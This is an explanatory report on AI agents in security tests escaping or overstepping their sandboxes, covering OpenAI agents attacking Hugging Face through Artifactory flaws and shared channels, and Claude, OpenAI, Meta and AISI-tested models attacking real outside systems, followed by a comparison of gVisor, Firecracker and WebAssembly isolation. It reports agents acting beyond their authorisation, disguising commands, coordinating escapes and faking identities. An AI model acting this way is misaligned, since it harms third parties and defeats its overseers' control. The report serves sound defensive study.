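| Artifactory's code | At least four previously unknown flaws | Boundary flaws |
| Shared Artifactory login | Artifactory could not tell one run from another | Misconfiguration |
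| Kernel beneath Artifactory | Agents exploited a publicly known flaw | Boundary flaw |
| Clean-up | The stolen key stayed where other agents could read it | Misconfiguration |
| **Other companies** | | |
| Modal's platform | Agents controlled one customer's container but not the platform | Held |
| Hugging Face's dataset processing | Uploaded data could run commands | Boundary flaw |
| Hugging Face's cluster permissions | One credential opened several clusters | Misconfiguration |
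| Hugging Face's build system | According to Anzenna, its policy blocked a malicious build script | Held |

Agents began reaching the internet on July 8, the day before the first agent became root on its virtual machine. They could send requests to Artifactory from inside their containers, so even a perfect container or hypervisor would not have prevented the initial escape.

The outbound controls stopped one agent from connecting directly to the internet, even after it had become root on its virtual machine. It got out only by going through Artifactory, which OpenAI had connected to both the agents and the internet. Like the management server that configures two boundaries in the earlier example, Artifactory was a shared component that could undo both the separation between agents and their separation from the internet.

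Artifactory's flaws fit two of the categories. The connection to Artifactory was a permitted channel, which OpenAI had provided for installing packages. The flaws let agents use that channel for other things, so they were also defects in something OpenAI relied on as a boundary. JFrog can patch these defects, but only an operator can decide whether a server that agents can reach should have internet access.

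Willison (2026) notes that the release notes for Artifactory 7.161.15 list eight CVEs credited to OpenAI staff. The flaws in OpenAI's report were in different features, including an old function for renewing tokens, the storage of container images and the handling of Ruby packages. The flaw in image storage, CVE-2026-66384, arose because Artifactory interpreted one request in two ways, much as CRI-O and its helper program interpreted the same input differently in 2022.

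This is good evidence that complexity contributed to the escape. An agent that installs only Python libraries has no use for the code that handles Ruby packages, but it could still attack that code. A server holding a fixed set of files that staff had downloaded in advance would not need most of these features. However, less code would not have fixed the shared login or the message board, because those came from how OpenAI had set up the system.

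The repair of July 5 and 6 had the same weakness as some of the fixes to runc and the NVIDIA toolkit. It closed the routes that responders had found but left agents connected to a large program with internet access. The agents found another route in less than two days.

Ignoring the warnings gave the agents more time, though it did not in itself give them a way out. Twenty-two days passed between the alert of June 27 and the one that led OpenAI to stop the test. Stopping that run in June might have prevented the outage, though agents in other runs had known how to reach the internet since May. The responders would also have needed to recognise that the scanning, the messages and the earlier internet access were parts of the same problem.

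### A new adversary or an old mistake?

OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack without authorisation. It argues that security teams can no longer assume that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" and attributes it partly to misalignment, meaning that the models pursued aims their developers did not intend.

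The evidence of misalignment is strong. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and some of them wrote in their reasoning that doing so was probably unauthorised, then did it anyway. Others read the same message board and refused to take part, so opportunity alone does not explain the attack. OpenAI also found that agents had increasingly probed the systems around them during one of the research model's training runs, and that some had earned rewards by doing so.

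After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked outside infrastructure while taking ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the instructions and agent software from its commercial products. These experiments, which OpenAI calls preliminary, suggest that a model's instructions can greatly reduce the number of attempts, even when the sandbox stays the same.

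In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Marius Horatau (2026) blames the incident less on AI than on a shared component with network access that every agent could reach, and calls this "just bad design". Horatau points out that web browser designers have long assumed that attackers will sometimes break the sandbox, so they add further defences to limit the damage. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, similarly calls the incident more of a systems problem than an alignment problem.

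Much of the record supports Horatau. The message board did not depend on a flaw, many runs shared a login, the on-call team let a suspicious run continue, and the clean-up left a stolen key where other agents could find it. The breach at Hugging Face also depended on the kind of excess permissions that surveys find in many organisations. A competent reviewer could have found most of these problems before the agents did.

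But "ordinary" poorly describes what the agents then did with them. They found at least four unknown flaws in a commercial product within about three weeks, and they defeated a repair that would probably have stopped a less capable intruder for much longer. Horatau's more careful claim, that the model and its environment jointly produced the results, fits the facts better than the title does.

The agents' cooperation is the best argument for treating them as a new kind of adversary. Wijk and colleagues found that agents working together reached milestones they could not have reached alone, partly because some ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks. One agent gave others hundreds of assignments. But the agents could cooperate only because Artifactory let them communicate, so separating them better would have removed much of what was new about the threat.

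Hugging Face's assessment falls between these views. A human attacker could have found and used the same flaws, but the agents tested many more routes and replaced failed ones faster. The company concludes that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". The large share of failed actions supports this, because a person who failed that often would probably have run out of time or patience, whereas the agents could keep going through thousands of failures over a weekend.

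The two explanations are compatible, because misalignment explains why the agents tried to get out and poor separation explains why they succeeded. Horatau's explanation is more useful to someone building a sandbox to test hacking skills, because the test involves attacking things and the designer should assume that the model will attack the sandbox too. A company using agents for routine work can also benefit from models that rarely try to escape.

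Others disagreed about whether the incident deserved the attention it received. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argued on July 29 that self-serving hype was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes, while Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications. The reports of August 26 weaken any suggestion that OpenAI had exaggerated what its agents did, since Wijk and colleagues confirmed the scale of the attack from the agents' own messages. The technical record cannot settle Klonick's separate concern about regulation.

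### What OpenAI changed

In an emergency response on July 20, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, required every research run in the container service to use a microVM and, at first, cut off all outbound traffic from those runs. It then removed Artifactory from the environment. By July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

The permanent design puts high-risk code in virtual machines and adds two layers of network control, one around each sandbox and one around the whole cluster. It bars high-risk runs from reaching the internet, even indirectly, except through a service that stores copies of web content. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that these runs can reach. Further controls are meant to stop a compromised program from changing its own network limits, as the agents did when they created public entry points.

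Of these measures, the microVMs would have done the least to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents left through the network. They would not have prevented the kernel escape of July 19 either, unless OpenAI had also put Artifactory in one, because the container was Artifactory's and not an agent's. Removing Artifactory and adding independent network controls address the route the agents took much more directly.

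The stored web content could become the next weak point, because it is another shared service that agents can reach and OpenAI may let some lower-risk runs use it to fetch live pages. Its safety will depend on how much code the agents can reach, whether they can write to it and whether they share a login. A read-only store with no live connection would remove most of the dangers Artifactory created, but it would be less useful.

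OpenAI is also developing tools that use its own models to test the new barriers regularly, and eventually continuously, which makes sense given how quickly the agents got around the July repair. It has expanded its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and says the current system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Under that rule, the on-call team would have had to justify letting the June run continue if the system had rated the alert as severe.

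OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. On August 26 its largest planned run was still on hold while it used smaller ones to check the models' behaviour and the new safeguards. OpenAI says the work has caused significant costs and delays. That may partly explain why the original environment was so permissive, since isolation strong enough to stop these agents also slows research.

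### What one case can prove

Unlike the models in SandboxEscapeBench and Dinaburg's test, these agents tried to get out without being told to. Although it is a single case, the incident shows that agents can combine unknown flaws, excess permissions and legitimate connections in a real company's systems, and that agents without direct internet access are not necessarily cut off from the internet.

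The incident is much weaker evidence of how often such attacks happen. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If that means between 20,000 and 100,000, the 700 that attacked Hugging Face were between 0.7% and 3.5% of the total. But the agents shared discoveries and influenced one another, so the attack was closer to one event than to 700 independent ones. The conditions were also extreme, with hacking tasks that were sometimes impossible, no safety filters and far more computing effort than customers can buy. A company whose agents repair checkout pages can't use these percentages to estimate its own risk.

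The incident also cannot show that complex sandboxes fail more often than simple ones, because nobody ran the same agents in a simpler sandbox for comparison. It is reasonable to claim that a plainer package server would have contained the agents, but that claim is inferred from the flaws they used, and they might have found others.

The evidence is strongest where separate records agree. Hugging Face's logs and the files OpenAI recovered pointed to the same server, outside account and stolen credentials. OpenAI is the main source for what happened before July 7 and after July 13, because the independent investigation largely excluded those periods. Wijk and colleagues also relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated showed agents disguising some of their commands, though only on a small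 scale.

Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, a study published on September 25 of the public traces the agents left behind, reported many behaviours that neither company had described. To learn how common such incidents are, researchers would need reports from many companies, including cases where an agent tried to escape and failed. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log these cases systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, and that Anthropic has already reported similar incidents.

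## Incidents in which agents found an open internet connection

OpenAI's disclosure of July 21 prompted Anthropic to search its own records for agents that had reached the internet from supposedly sealed test environments. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on July 30, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The six runs made up three incidents and affected three organisations. The models used an internet connection that was already open and did not defeat any isolation mechanism.

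### Four scenarios with the same fault

All three incidents happened in or around environments run by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a flag. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that the exercise was a simulation without internet access, but some of the machines had a live connection. Anthropic also set no limits on where the model could look. The models ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's commercial products.

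In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 made no progress against its fictional target and found a real company with a matching name online. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In every run the model recognised that the company was real but carried on, twice reasoning that the company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public index, expecting the fictional company to install it. Fifteen real systems ran the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. It had reasoned early on that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that the internet it could see was simulated.

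In the third incident, an unnamed research model lost its target partway through the exercise, looked for alternatives and broke into another company's application. It stopped when it identified the system as real and unconnected with the exercise.

Anthropic found a fourth incident in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and described it in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on September 9, 2026. In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task. An error in Anthropic's test software kept the model from ending it, and the model tried seven more times. It also got into an outside party's machine, which it treated as part of the exercise.

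When Anthropic re-ran the research model from the point where it had decided to stop, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the re-runs, which makes the original decision less reassuring than it looked in July. Anthropic also withdrew its earlier explanation that the models attacked real systems because they believed them to be simulated. It now thinks their reasoning was biased towards that conclusion. When Anthropic showed Mythos 5 the evidence from its run one piece at a time, the model judged 79% of it to come from real systems, compared with about 1% during the run. Sandbox designers therefore can't rely on a model to notice that it has left the exercise and turn back.

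### What one run in 23,500 measures

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This figure combines how often testers left an internet connection open with how often a model that found one used it to attack a third party. In July Anthropic gave only the total number of runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, so nobody can separate the two rates. The figure does not measure the chance that an agent will escape from a sandbox, because these agents already had an open connection.

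Four of the six runs repeated one exercise and hit the same company because of the same coincidence of names, so the six are not all independent evidence. Counting incidents instead of runs gives a rate of one in 47,000.

The choice of denominator matters even more. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, many of them from training or from tests unrelated to hacking. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million. The wider search lowered the rate by a factor of nearly 3,000, though no sandbox had changed.

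The conditions were also unlike those of ordinary work. Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and the task was to attack something. An agent repairing the online store's checkout page would usually finish much sooner and have no reason to break into another company, but its sandbox would be more likely to have an internet connection.

### One supplier, several customers

Irregular ran the same tests for other AI companies. On August 4, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had exploited a real website in the same way, after the name of a fictional target matched the site's domain. OpenAI's models, too, had been told they had no internet access.

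Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that a similar incident had occurred. In a statement carried by The News, Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of its models internet access during an evaluation, and that the model had exploited a vulnerability in another party's service. US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to Meta on August 7 to ask how the misconfiguration arose, whether anyone had monitored the test and when Meta had told the affected organisation. Blunt Rochester (2026) also referred to "successful efforts by these models to gain unauthorized internet access". That description fits OpenAI's agents in July, but the models at Irregular didn't have to bypass any restrictions to reach the internet.

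Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes all the disclosures to one underlying issue in a single scenario. Irregular's engineers had invented a company name, and their background check missed that it matched a little-known real domain. This explains the attacks by Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's models, but not everything Anthropic found. Anthropic's four incidents involved four different scenarios, all with an open internet connection, and the matching name mattered in only one.

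No isolation software failed in these incidents. The settings allowed the traffic, so a kernel mathematically proven correct would have carried it too. Simple software leaks as surely as complex software when a setting is wrong, so these incidents are evidence against the view that sandboxes leak mainly because they contain too much code.

However, the setting was wrong only because Anthropic had written its prompt for a sealed environment. Irregular considers controlled internet access critical to some realistic tests, so someone reviewing its network alone could have taken the connection for a design choice. Reviewing Anthropic's prompt alone would have revealed no error either. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the misconfiguration. The CRI-O flaw of 2022 arose from a similar mismatch between two programs.

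Dividing responsibility for a sandbox between organisations therefore adds complexity, because it introduces assumptions that neither side can check alone. It can also spread the consequences of a mistake. In this case, one supplier's error exposed outsiders to models from three companies.

In April, Anthropic began a large effort to harden its systems, which included blocking outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default. It temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, concedes that this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

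One could object that counting every misunderstanding as complexity makes the claim that complexity causes leaks true by definition. Misunderstandings are easier to deal with than complexity in the software itself, though. An engineer can discover an open connection by trying to use it, while nobody can test the Linux kernel completely.

The layout of these exercises made checking for an open internet connection harder than it sounds. Opus 4.7's container had direct internet access, but in the other incidents the agents got out through other machines in the exercise or with credentials they found there, so a test from the agent's own container might have found nothing. The check would have had to cover every machine the agent could take over, and the number of those machines depends on how complex the environment is.

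### Checks before each run

Anthropic concluded in August that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It paused its hacking evaluations of unreleased models while it added more layers. One is an automated monitor that blocks an action when a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, then ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to more strongly isolated environments.

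Anthropic then searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations. Among runs that used its own sandbox tools, it found none in which a model had broken through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find that models had exploited various misconfigurations, though none led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox. This fits the results of SandboxEscapeBench, where models exploited misconfigurations much more easily than software flaws. The lack of breakouts is only modest evidence that the boundaries are strong, because a model that finds a useful misconfiguration has no need to attack them.

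Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to adopt a set of practices, and says it follows them itself. The table lists the main practices and the failures they address.

| Practice | Related failure |
|---|---|
| Before each evaluation, verify that the sandbox can connect only to the model's own service, unless the test needs the internet | The connection was open in all four incidents |
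| Have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and try to escape, under close supervision | Some routes to the internet ran through other parts of the exercise |
| Confirm that the task has a solution | Two models lost access to their targets |
| Tell the model what is out of bounds | The prompts described the environment but set no limits |
| Monitor each run as it happens and stop it if it leaves its scope | Attacks went unnoticed for months |

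Checking that a task has a solution would probably not have prevented the incidents with the research model and the early Opus 4.6. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and Opus 4.6 broke its own target, so both tasks were presumably solvable at the start. A working way to give up might have helped more. When Anthropic re-ran the research model with permission to end a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of finding its target gone.

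Written limits alone are also weak protection. Anthropic inserted a reminder of the task's scope into the Mythos 5 transcript just before a harmful action, and the model stopped 90% of the time. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped only 40% of the time. These were replays of an attack already in progress, so a limit in the original prompt might work better or worse. But the runs lasted for hundreds or thousands of actions, and a network rule remains equally effective throughout a run.

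These tests are difficult to monitor because, as Irregular points out, the logs of a hacking exercise are full of attacks by design, and the incidents usually came late in a run. A monitor needs to be told which targets are legitimate, which requires the agreement about scope that was missing in these incidents.

### Internet access by design

AISI, the UK institute that helped to build SandboxEscapeBench, deliberately connected its agents to the internet so that they could download tools and work under conditions like those of a real attacker. It had turned off the model developers' hacking filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet between July 25 and 28, 2026.

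In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created false identities to persuade a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it says that several attempts came close to succeeding and that the outcome depended on people's vigilance.

Agents took unauthorised action in ten of the 122 runs, or about 8%, but the rate varied widely between models. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35. The other five models took no unauthorised action in their combined 44 runs.

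This figure comes closer than Anthropic's to measuring what a model does with an open connection, since every agent had one. It still isn't a general rate, because AISI had misconfigured the prompt in some runs, which led agents to believe wrongly that they could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. The misconfiguration can't fully explain the behavior, since some agents acted the same way when they had the instructions they needed.

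The runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages and accounts on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI adds that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's model had left there. AISI had put its agents in virtual machines, but they could still leave things for each other through an open internet connection, as OpenAI's agents did through Artifactory.

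No agent escaped its virtual machine, and AISI says that none tried to escape or to attack AISI's systems. The internet connection was a permitted channel, so stronger isolation of the virtual machines would have made no difference.

In *Incident Report*, Willison (2026) was surprised that AISI had used no network sandboxing, but called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given that the filters were also off. This criticism is a little too easy in hindsight, since AISI reports that it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and was too slow to revisit the decision. But the stated purpose of the internet access was to let agents download tools, which rarely requires the ability to send messages to strangers. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks that agents could attack and several systems they could not. AISI had not told the agents how they could use the internet.

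AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, and staff stopped every run within about an hour of the alert. The institute is now building finer network controls into its simulated networks and will require a justification for each grant of internet access. The agents in AISI's test faced no obstacle to reaching the internet. A package proxy like OpenAI's or a list of approved destinations like Vercel's would have been one, although both of those controls failed.

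The case of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is less clear. The security start-up Frontier Security said that the model had escaped a testing environment developed by AISI, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say*. Frontier Security, not AISI, ran the test. Ticong's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (2026) reports a dispute over the model's behaviour and how the testers had configured the environment. The testers' statement is good evidence that Kimi K3 reached the internet, but whether it escaped is disputed, so the case should not count as a broken boundary.

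### How much the companies' own reviews can establish

A company that admits its model attacked strangers is probably telling the truth about the attack, because the admission is embarrassing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Irregular also all say that the connection was open by mistake. Their accounts are not fully independent, since OpenAI based part of its account on Irregular's investigation.

Such reviews are much less reliable for ruling out other incidents. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts with internet access, including the fourth incident, from about six months earlier. The second search checked all 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then examined the 9.2 million that were flagged. Anthropic found no other incident "of similar or worse severity", but this does not rule out milder ones. Outsiders are unlikely to reveal any incidents that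 Anthropic missed, because the two organisations it had reached by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions.

Speed also affected the details Anthropic reported. Its July account did not mention that Opus 4.7 had deleted a user's account from the real company's system, a fact it added in September. In July Anthropic also described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but by September it was treating them as both. It attributes its earlier overconfidence partly to wanting to disclose quickly. That was a reasonable choice, but it means that first reports of this kind should be read as provisional.

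There is also no way to tell how many companies have looked for such incidents and found none, or how many have not looked. Irregular delayed its own account until all the relevant customers had commented publicly.

METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with access to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. The agreement, which Anthropic announced on September 9, runs for an initial eight weeks and can be extended. METR had not listed a report on the incidents among its publications by November 23, 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a separate project. It was based only on Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. AISI also plans a METR review of its own incident. Outsiders can already examine the Mythos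 5 case because Anthropic has published that transcript.

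## Smaller isolation layers: user-space kernels, microVMs and WebAssembly

A better isolation boundary would not have stopped the agents that Anthropic and AISI had left with an open internet connection. The boundary matters more when an agent attacks the sandbox itself, as in Dinaburg's test, where the agent could search the large amount of code in QEMU and its supporting libraries for flaws. Engineers have tried to reduce that code in several ways. gVisor puts a separate program between the agent and the host's kernel, Firecracker is a hypervisor that simulates very few devices, and WebAssembly lets a program call only the functions that its host passes to it.

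### gVisor

Google's gVisor can replace runc as the program that runs containers. Its main component, the Sentry, does much of a Linux kernel's work in user space, as an ordinary program without the kernel's privileges.

Suppose the online store's test suite opens a file. In a normal container, the request goes to the host's kernel. gVisor instead intercepts the request and passes it to the Sentry, which has its own code for processes, memory, networking and temporary files and can often handle the request itself. If the file is on the host, the Sentry sends a request to a second program, the Gofer, which opens it. The Sentry then reads the file with its own system call, and a seccomp filter limits which system calls it can make.

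*The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) examined a version of gVisor in which the Sentry offered programs 211 of Linux's 319 system calls but needed only 55 itself. Those 55 did not include the usual calls for opening files and network connections, which gVisor's engineers had identified as common routes of attack. An attacker who exploits a bug in the Sentry therefore controls only a restricted program and needs another flaw to take over the host.

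The extra steps take time. The table shows how much slower gVisor was than an ordinary container in the same tests.

| Operation | Slowdown under gVisor |
|---|---|
| Creating and removing a container | 1.1 times |
| Simple system call | 2.2 times |
| Allocating memory | 2.5 times (compared with no container) |
| Downloading a large file | 2.8 times |
| Reading small files | 11 times |
| Opening and closing a temporary file inside the Sentry | 12 times |
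| Opening and closing a file on the host | 216 times |

Opening and closing a file on the host took only about half a millisecond, but a coding agent may open thousands of files to install a library and run its tests. Importing a Python library usually took two to four times as long when its files were on the host.

Some of these figures are out of date. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift, 2020) found that gVisor's network speed had risen by nearly 800% in less than a year. gVisor's developers have since let the Sentry open many files without the Gofer. gVisor's *Performance Guide* distinguishes implementation overhead, which better code can reduce, from the structural overhead of sending every system call through more software.

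The slowdown from gVisor's design depends on how often a program makes system calls, so it barely slows programs that mostly calculate. Engineers at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, writing for gVisor (2021), reported that most of their applications made fewer than 200,000 calls a second. In Young and colleagues' tests, gVisor added about 0.34 microseconds to a simple call. At that rate, 200,000 calls a second would use roughly 7% of one processor core's time.

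### Firecracker

AWS built Firecracker for Lambda, where programs from many customers share each server. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) explains that the usual choice was between virtual machines, which were more secure, and containers, which had less overhead.

Much of the overhead was memory. A server with a terabyte of memory can hold about 8,000 of the smallest Lambda functions, which use 128 MB each. Agache and colleagues measured an overhead of 131 MB per virtual machine under QEMU, more than doubling the memory that such a function would need. Firecracker's overhead was about 3 MB.

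Firecracker is small because it simulates only a disk, a network card and a few other devices, with no USB, video or audio hardware, and leaves jobs such as scheduling to the host's kernel. It had about 50,000 lines of code, compared with the 1.4 million that *Understanding the Firecracker VMM* (2021) gives for QEMU. Both hypervisors normally also rely on KVM in the host's kernel. Firecracker's developers wrote it in Rust, which prevents many memory errors.

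Firecracker's companion program, the jailer, adds another barrier. *Firecracker, io_uring and validating layers of defense* (antiTree, 2026) explains that the jailer starts with root privileges, creates a restricted environment from namespaces and cgroups, drops its privileges and then replaces itself with Firecracker. An attacker who broke out of the guest into Firecracker would therefore control an unprivileged process with a limited view of the host.

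A Firecracker microVM started in about 100 milliseconds, or 150 including the time to process the request. Its main weakness was disk speed. It managed about 13,000 disk operations a second on hardware capable of more than 340,000, which would matter to an agent that compiles large programs.

The Firecracker project's website now lists five simulated devices, a start-up time under 125 milliseconds and less than 5 MiB of memory overhead. The time and memory figures are essentially the same as those in *Study of Firecracker MicroVM* (2020). AWS sells Lambda MicroVMs, a service that can keep an agent's sandbox, including its memory and files, for up to eight hours.

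Kata Containers is a container runtime that works with existing tools such as Kubernetes but starts each pod in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The operator chooses the hypervisor, such as Firecracker or QEMU, so two Kata installations can expose very different amounts of code.

A unikernel is smaller still. It combines a single program with only the operating-system functions it needs and runs as a virtual machine. This suits a fixed web server, but an agent needs a shell that can start other programs. Agache and colleagues ruled out unikernels because Lambda had to run customers' existing programs unchanged.

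### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a compact format for compiled code. Browser makers designed it to run programs in web pages, and companies now use it on servers too. A WebAssembly program has no built-in way to call the operating system.

A developer compiles a program into a WebAssembly module, which includes a list of the outside functions it needs. A runtime such as Wasmtime checks the module, translates it into machine code and gives it a block of memory. The translated code can't read or write outside that block except through functions the host supplies. WebAssembly has no instruction for system calls, so if the host supplies only a function that looks up a price, the module can't open a file or contact a server.

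Modules that need files can use WASI, a standard set of functions for tasks such as reading and writing. The host gives the module references to particular folders, and the module can open only what is inside them. These references work like Hardy's capabilities.

WebAssembly's protection depends on the runtime translating the module correctly, which some research projects try to prove mathematically. It also depends on which functions the host passes in. If one of them runs arbitrary shell commands, the module could do almost everything that WebAssembly would otherwise prevent.

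### The host kernel underneath

An isolation layer's own code is only part of the code that matters, since the layer also uses the host's kernel. To measure this use, Anjali and colleagues ran four simple workloads for ten minutes each, testing calculation, networking, memory and file writing, and recorded which of the kernel's 806,318 lines ran.

| Set-up | System calls allowed to the host | Host kernel lines run | Increase over no isolation |
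|---|---|---|---|
| No isolation | All of about 350 | 63,163 | |
| Firecracker | 36 | 77,392 | 23% |
| Ordinary container | All except 44 | 90,595 | 43% |
| gVisor | 53 | 91,161 | 44% |

The host ran only about 15% less kernel code with Firecracker than with an ordinary container, and it ran slightly more with gVisor than with the container. Both results are surprising because the two designs allow so few system calls.

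A short list of permitted system calls can still run a lot of kernel code. The Sentry has to get memory and file contents from the host, so its calls run much of the same kernel code as a container's, though it makes them less often. The kernel's main function for mapping memory ran more than a million times for the container but 5,382 times for gVisor. Firecracker avoided much of the host's file and network code but added KVM. In the calculation test, it ran 6,071 lines in KVM's main directory, compared with 16 for the container.

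These results suggest that a smaller isolation layer is not always safer, because a flaw in the shared kernel code can undermine even a tiny hypervisor. gVisor also reimplements functions that the kernel already has, and Anjali and colleagues consider this duplication inherently more complicated.

But counting the lines that run does not measure how many an attacker can exploit. A hostile program in a container can choose from about 300 system calls and set the details of each one. Under gVisor, the same program can influence the kernel only through calls that the Sentry makes. The workloads were also harmless, so each count is closer to a minimum than to the full attack surface. The gap is probably largest for the container. Anjali and colleagues warn that such simple tests give only a hint about security.

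Firecracker's filter allowed 36 system calls in 2020, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted up to 55 in 2026. The two counts may not be exactly comparable, but they suggest that even a deliberately minimal hypervisor tends to grow.

### Flaws in the smaller designs

PwnEscape, the flaw in Linux's network code from Vercel's contest, illustrates the problem that Anjali and colleagues identified. Vercel's chief executive initially blamed KVM, according to Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026), but Yibelo, who discovered the flaw, stresses in *PwnEscape* that it was not in the hypervisor. In November 2026, OpenNET's *Выход из виртуального окружения Firecracker* (2026) reported a demonstration that used the flaw to escape a Firecracker microVM and run code as root on the host. Because the flaw was in Linux, removing every bug from Firecracker's 50,000 lines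 would not have prevented the escape.

Firecracker has also had flaws. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes a memory error in its optional support for PCI, a standard way of connecting devices. A root user in the guest could use it to crash Firecracker, and possibly to run code on the host with an unusual guest kernel or certain snapshot settings. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 8.7 or 7.5, depending on the version of the scoring system. Anthropic reported the flaw, and AWS fixed it in April.

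Firecracker's default way of connecting devices was not affected, but AWS warns that switching back to it may slow disk and network traffic. An operator who turned on PCI for speed would therefore have added the flawed code to the isolation boundary.

The jailer has had problems similar to runc's. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) reports that a user with access to the jailer's folder on the host could, in some circumstances, make the jailer overwrite other host files. An agent confined to the guest wouldn't normally have that access. antiTree describes another flaw, limited to Arm processors, in which the jailer changed a file as root without checking that it was the expected one. Developers have fixed both flaws.

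The CVE catalogue also lists flaws in the other designs. A 2018 flaw in gVisor (CVE-2018-19333) let an attacker overwrite the memory of privileged processes inside the sandbox but not escape from it. A 2020 flaw in Kata (CVE-2020-2026) was more serious, because a hostile guest could make the part of Kata on the host attach a container's files in the wrong place and potentially run code on the host. In 2023, Wasmtime's developers fixed a translation error (CVE-2023-26489) that let a module read and write memory outside its own block.

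All three designs still depend on complicated code outside the small part that their developers emphasise. The number of vulnerability entries is poor evidence of which is safest, because far more researchers examine Docker and the Linux kernel than examine Kata.

### Edera's rerun of SandboxEscapeBench

Edera sells a container runtime that runs each workload in a virtual machine with its own kernel, using a hypervisor based on the open-source Xen. Edera tested the runtime against SandboxEscapeBench's 18 scenarios and reported that the runtime blocked 16 outright and mitigated one, a kernel scenario. In the remaining scenario, an operator had attached the host's files to the sandbox, and Edera's testers could read and change them.

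Edera's claim of "zero escapes" therefore holds only if operators never attach those files. Edera also argues that the shared kernel, not misconfiguration, is the root cause of container escapes, but the one scenario in which it was exposed is a misconfiguration that a separate kernel did not fix. The product does prevent some other setup errors. For example, it won't start a container configured to share the host's network.

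Edera, the vendor, tested its own product and ran only 14 of the 18 scenarios. It assessed the other four without running them because they needed a kernel version or a component that the product lacks. For example, the two runc flaws can't work on a product without runc. This is an advantage, but a benchmark built from Docker's known weaknesses can't detect flaws in the software that Edera uses instead. A fully patched Docker host would also have blocked scenarios such as Dirty COW.

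In a second, more informative experiment, Edera gave Claude Opus 4.6 root access inside its sandbox, documentation of the product's design and answers to every question the model asked. The model spent several days looking for a new way out and didn't find one. However, Opus 4.6 was much worse than Mythos Preview at exploiting the known flaws in SandboxEscapeBench, so a stronger model might have found one.

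### A microVM with no network card

*Tracekit Box*, published in October 2026, is an open-source system that gives each agent's job its own Firecracker microVM with no network card. The microVM's only connection to the host is a direct link that carries commands, outgoing connections and the agent's finished work.

Suppose the store's agent tries to download a library. Its request goes over the link to a proxy on the host, which looks up the server's address and blocks internal addresses, including the one that supplies cloud credentials. A separate program, the signer, then decides whether to allow the connection and adds the decision to a signed record. If the server is not on the operator's list, the request also waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it. The agent can't reach the proxy's settings or the signer, and the real credentials stay on the host.

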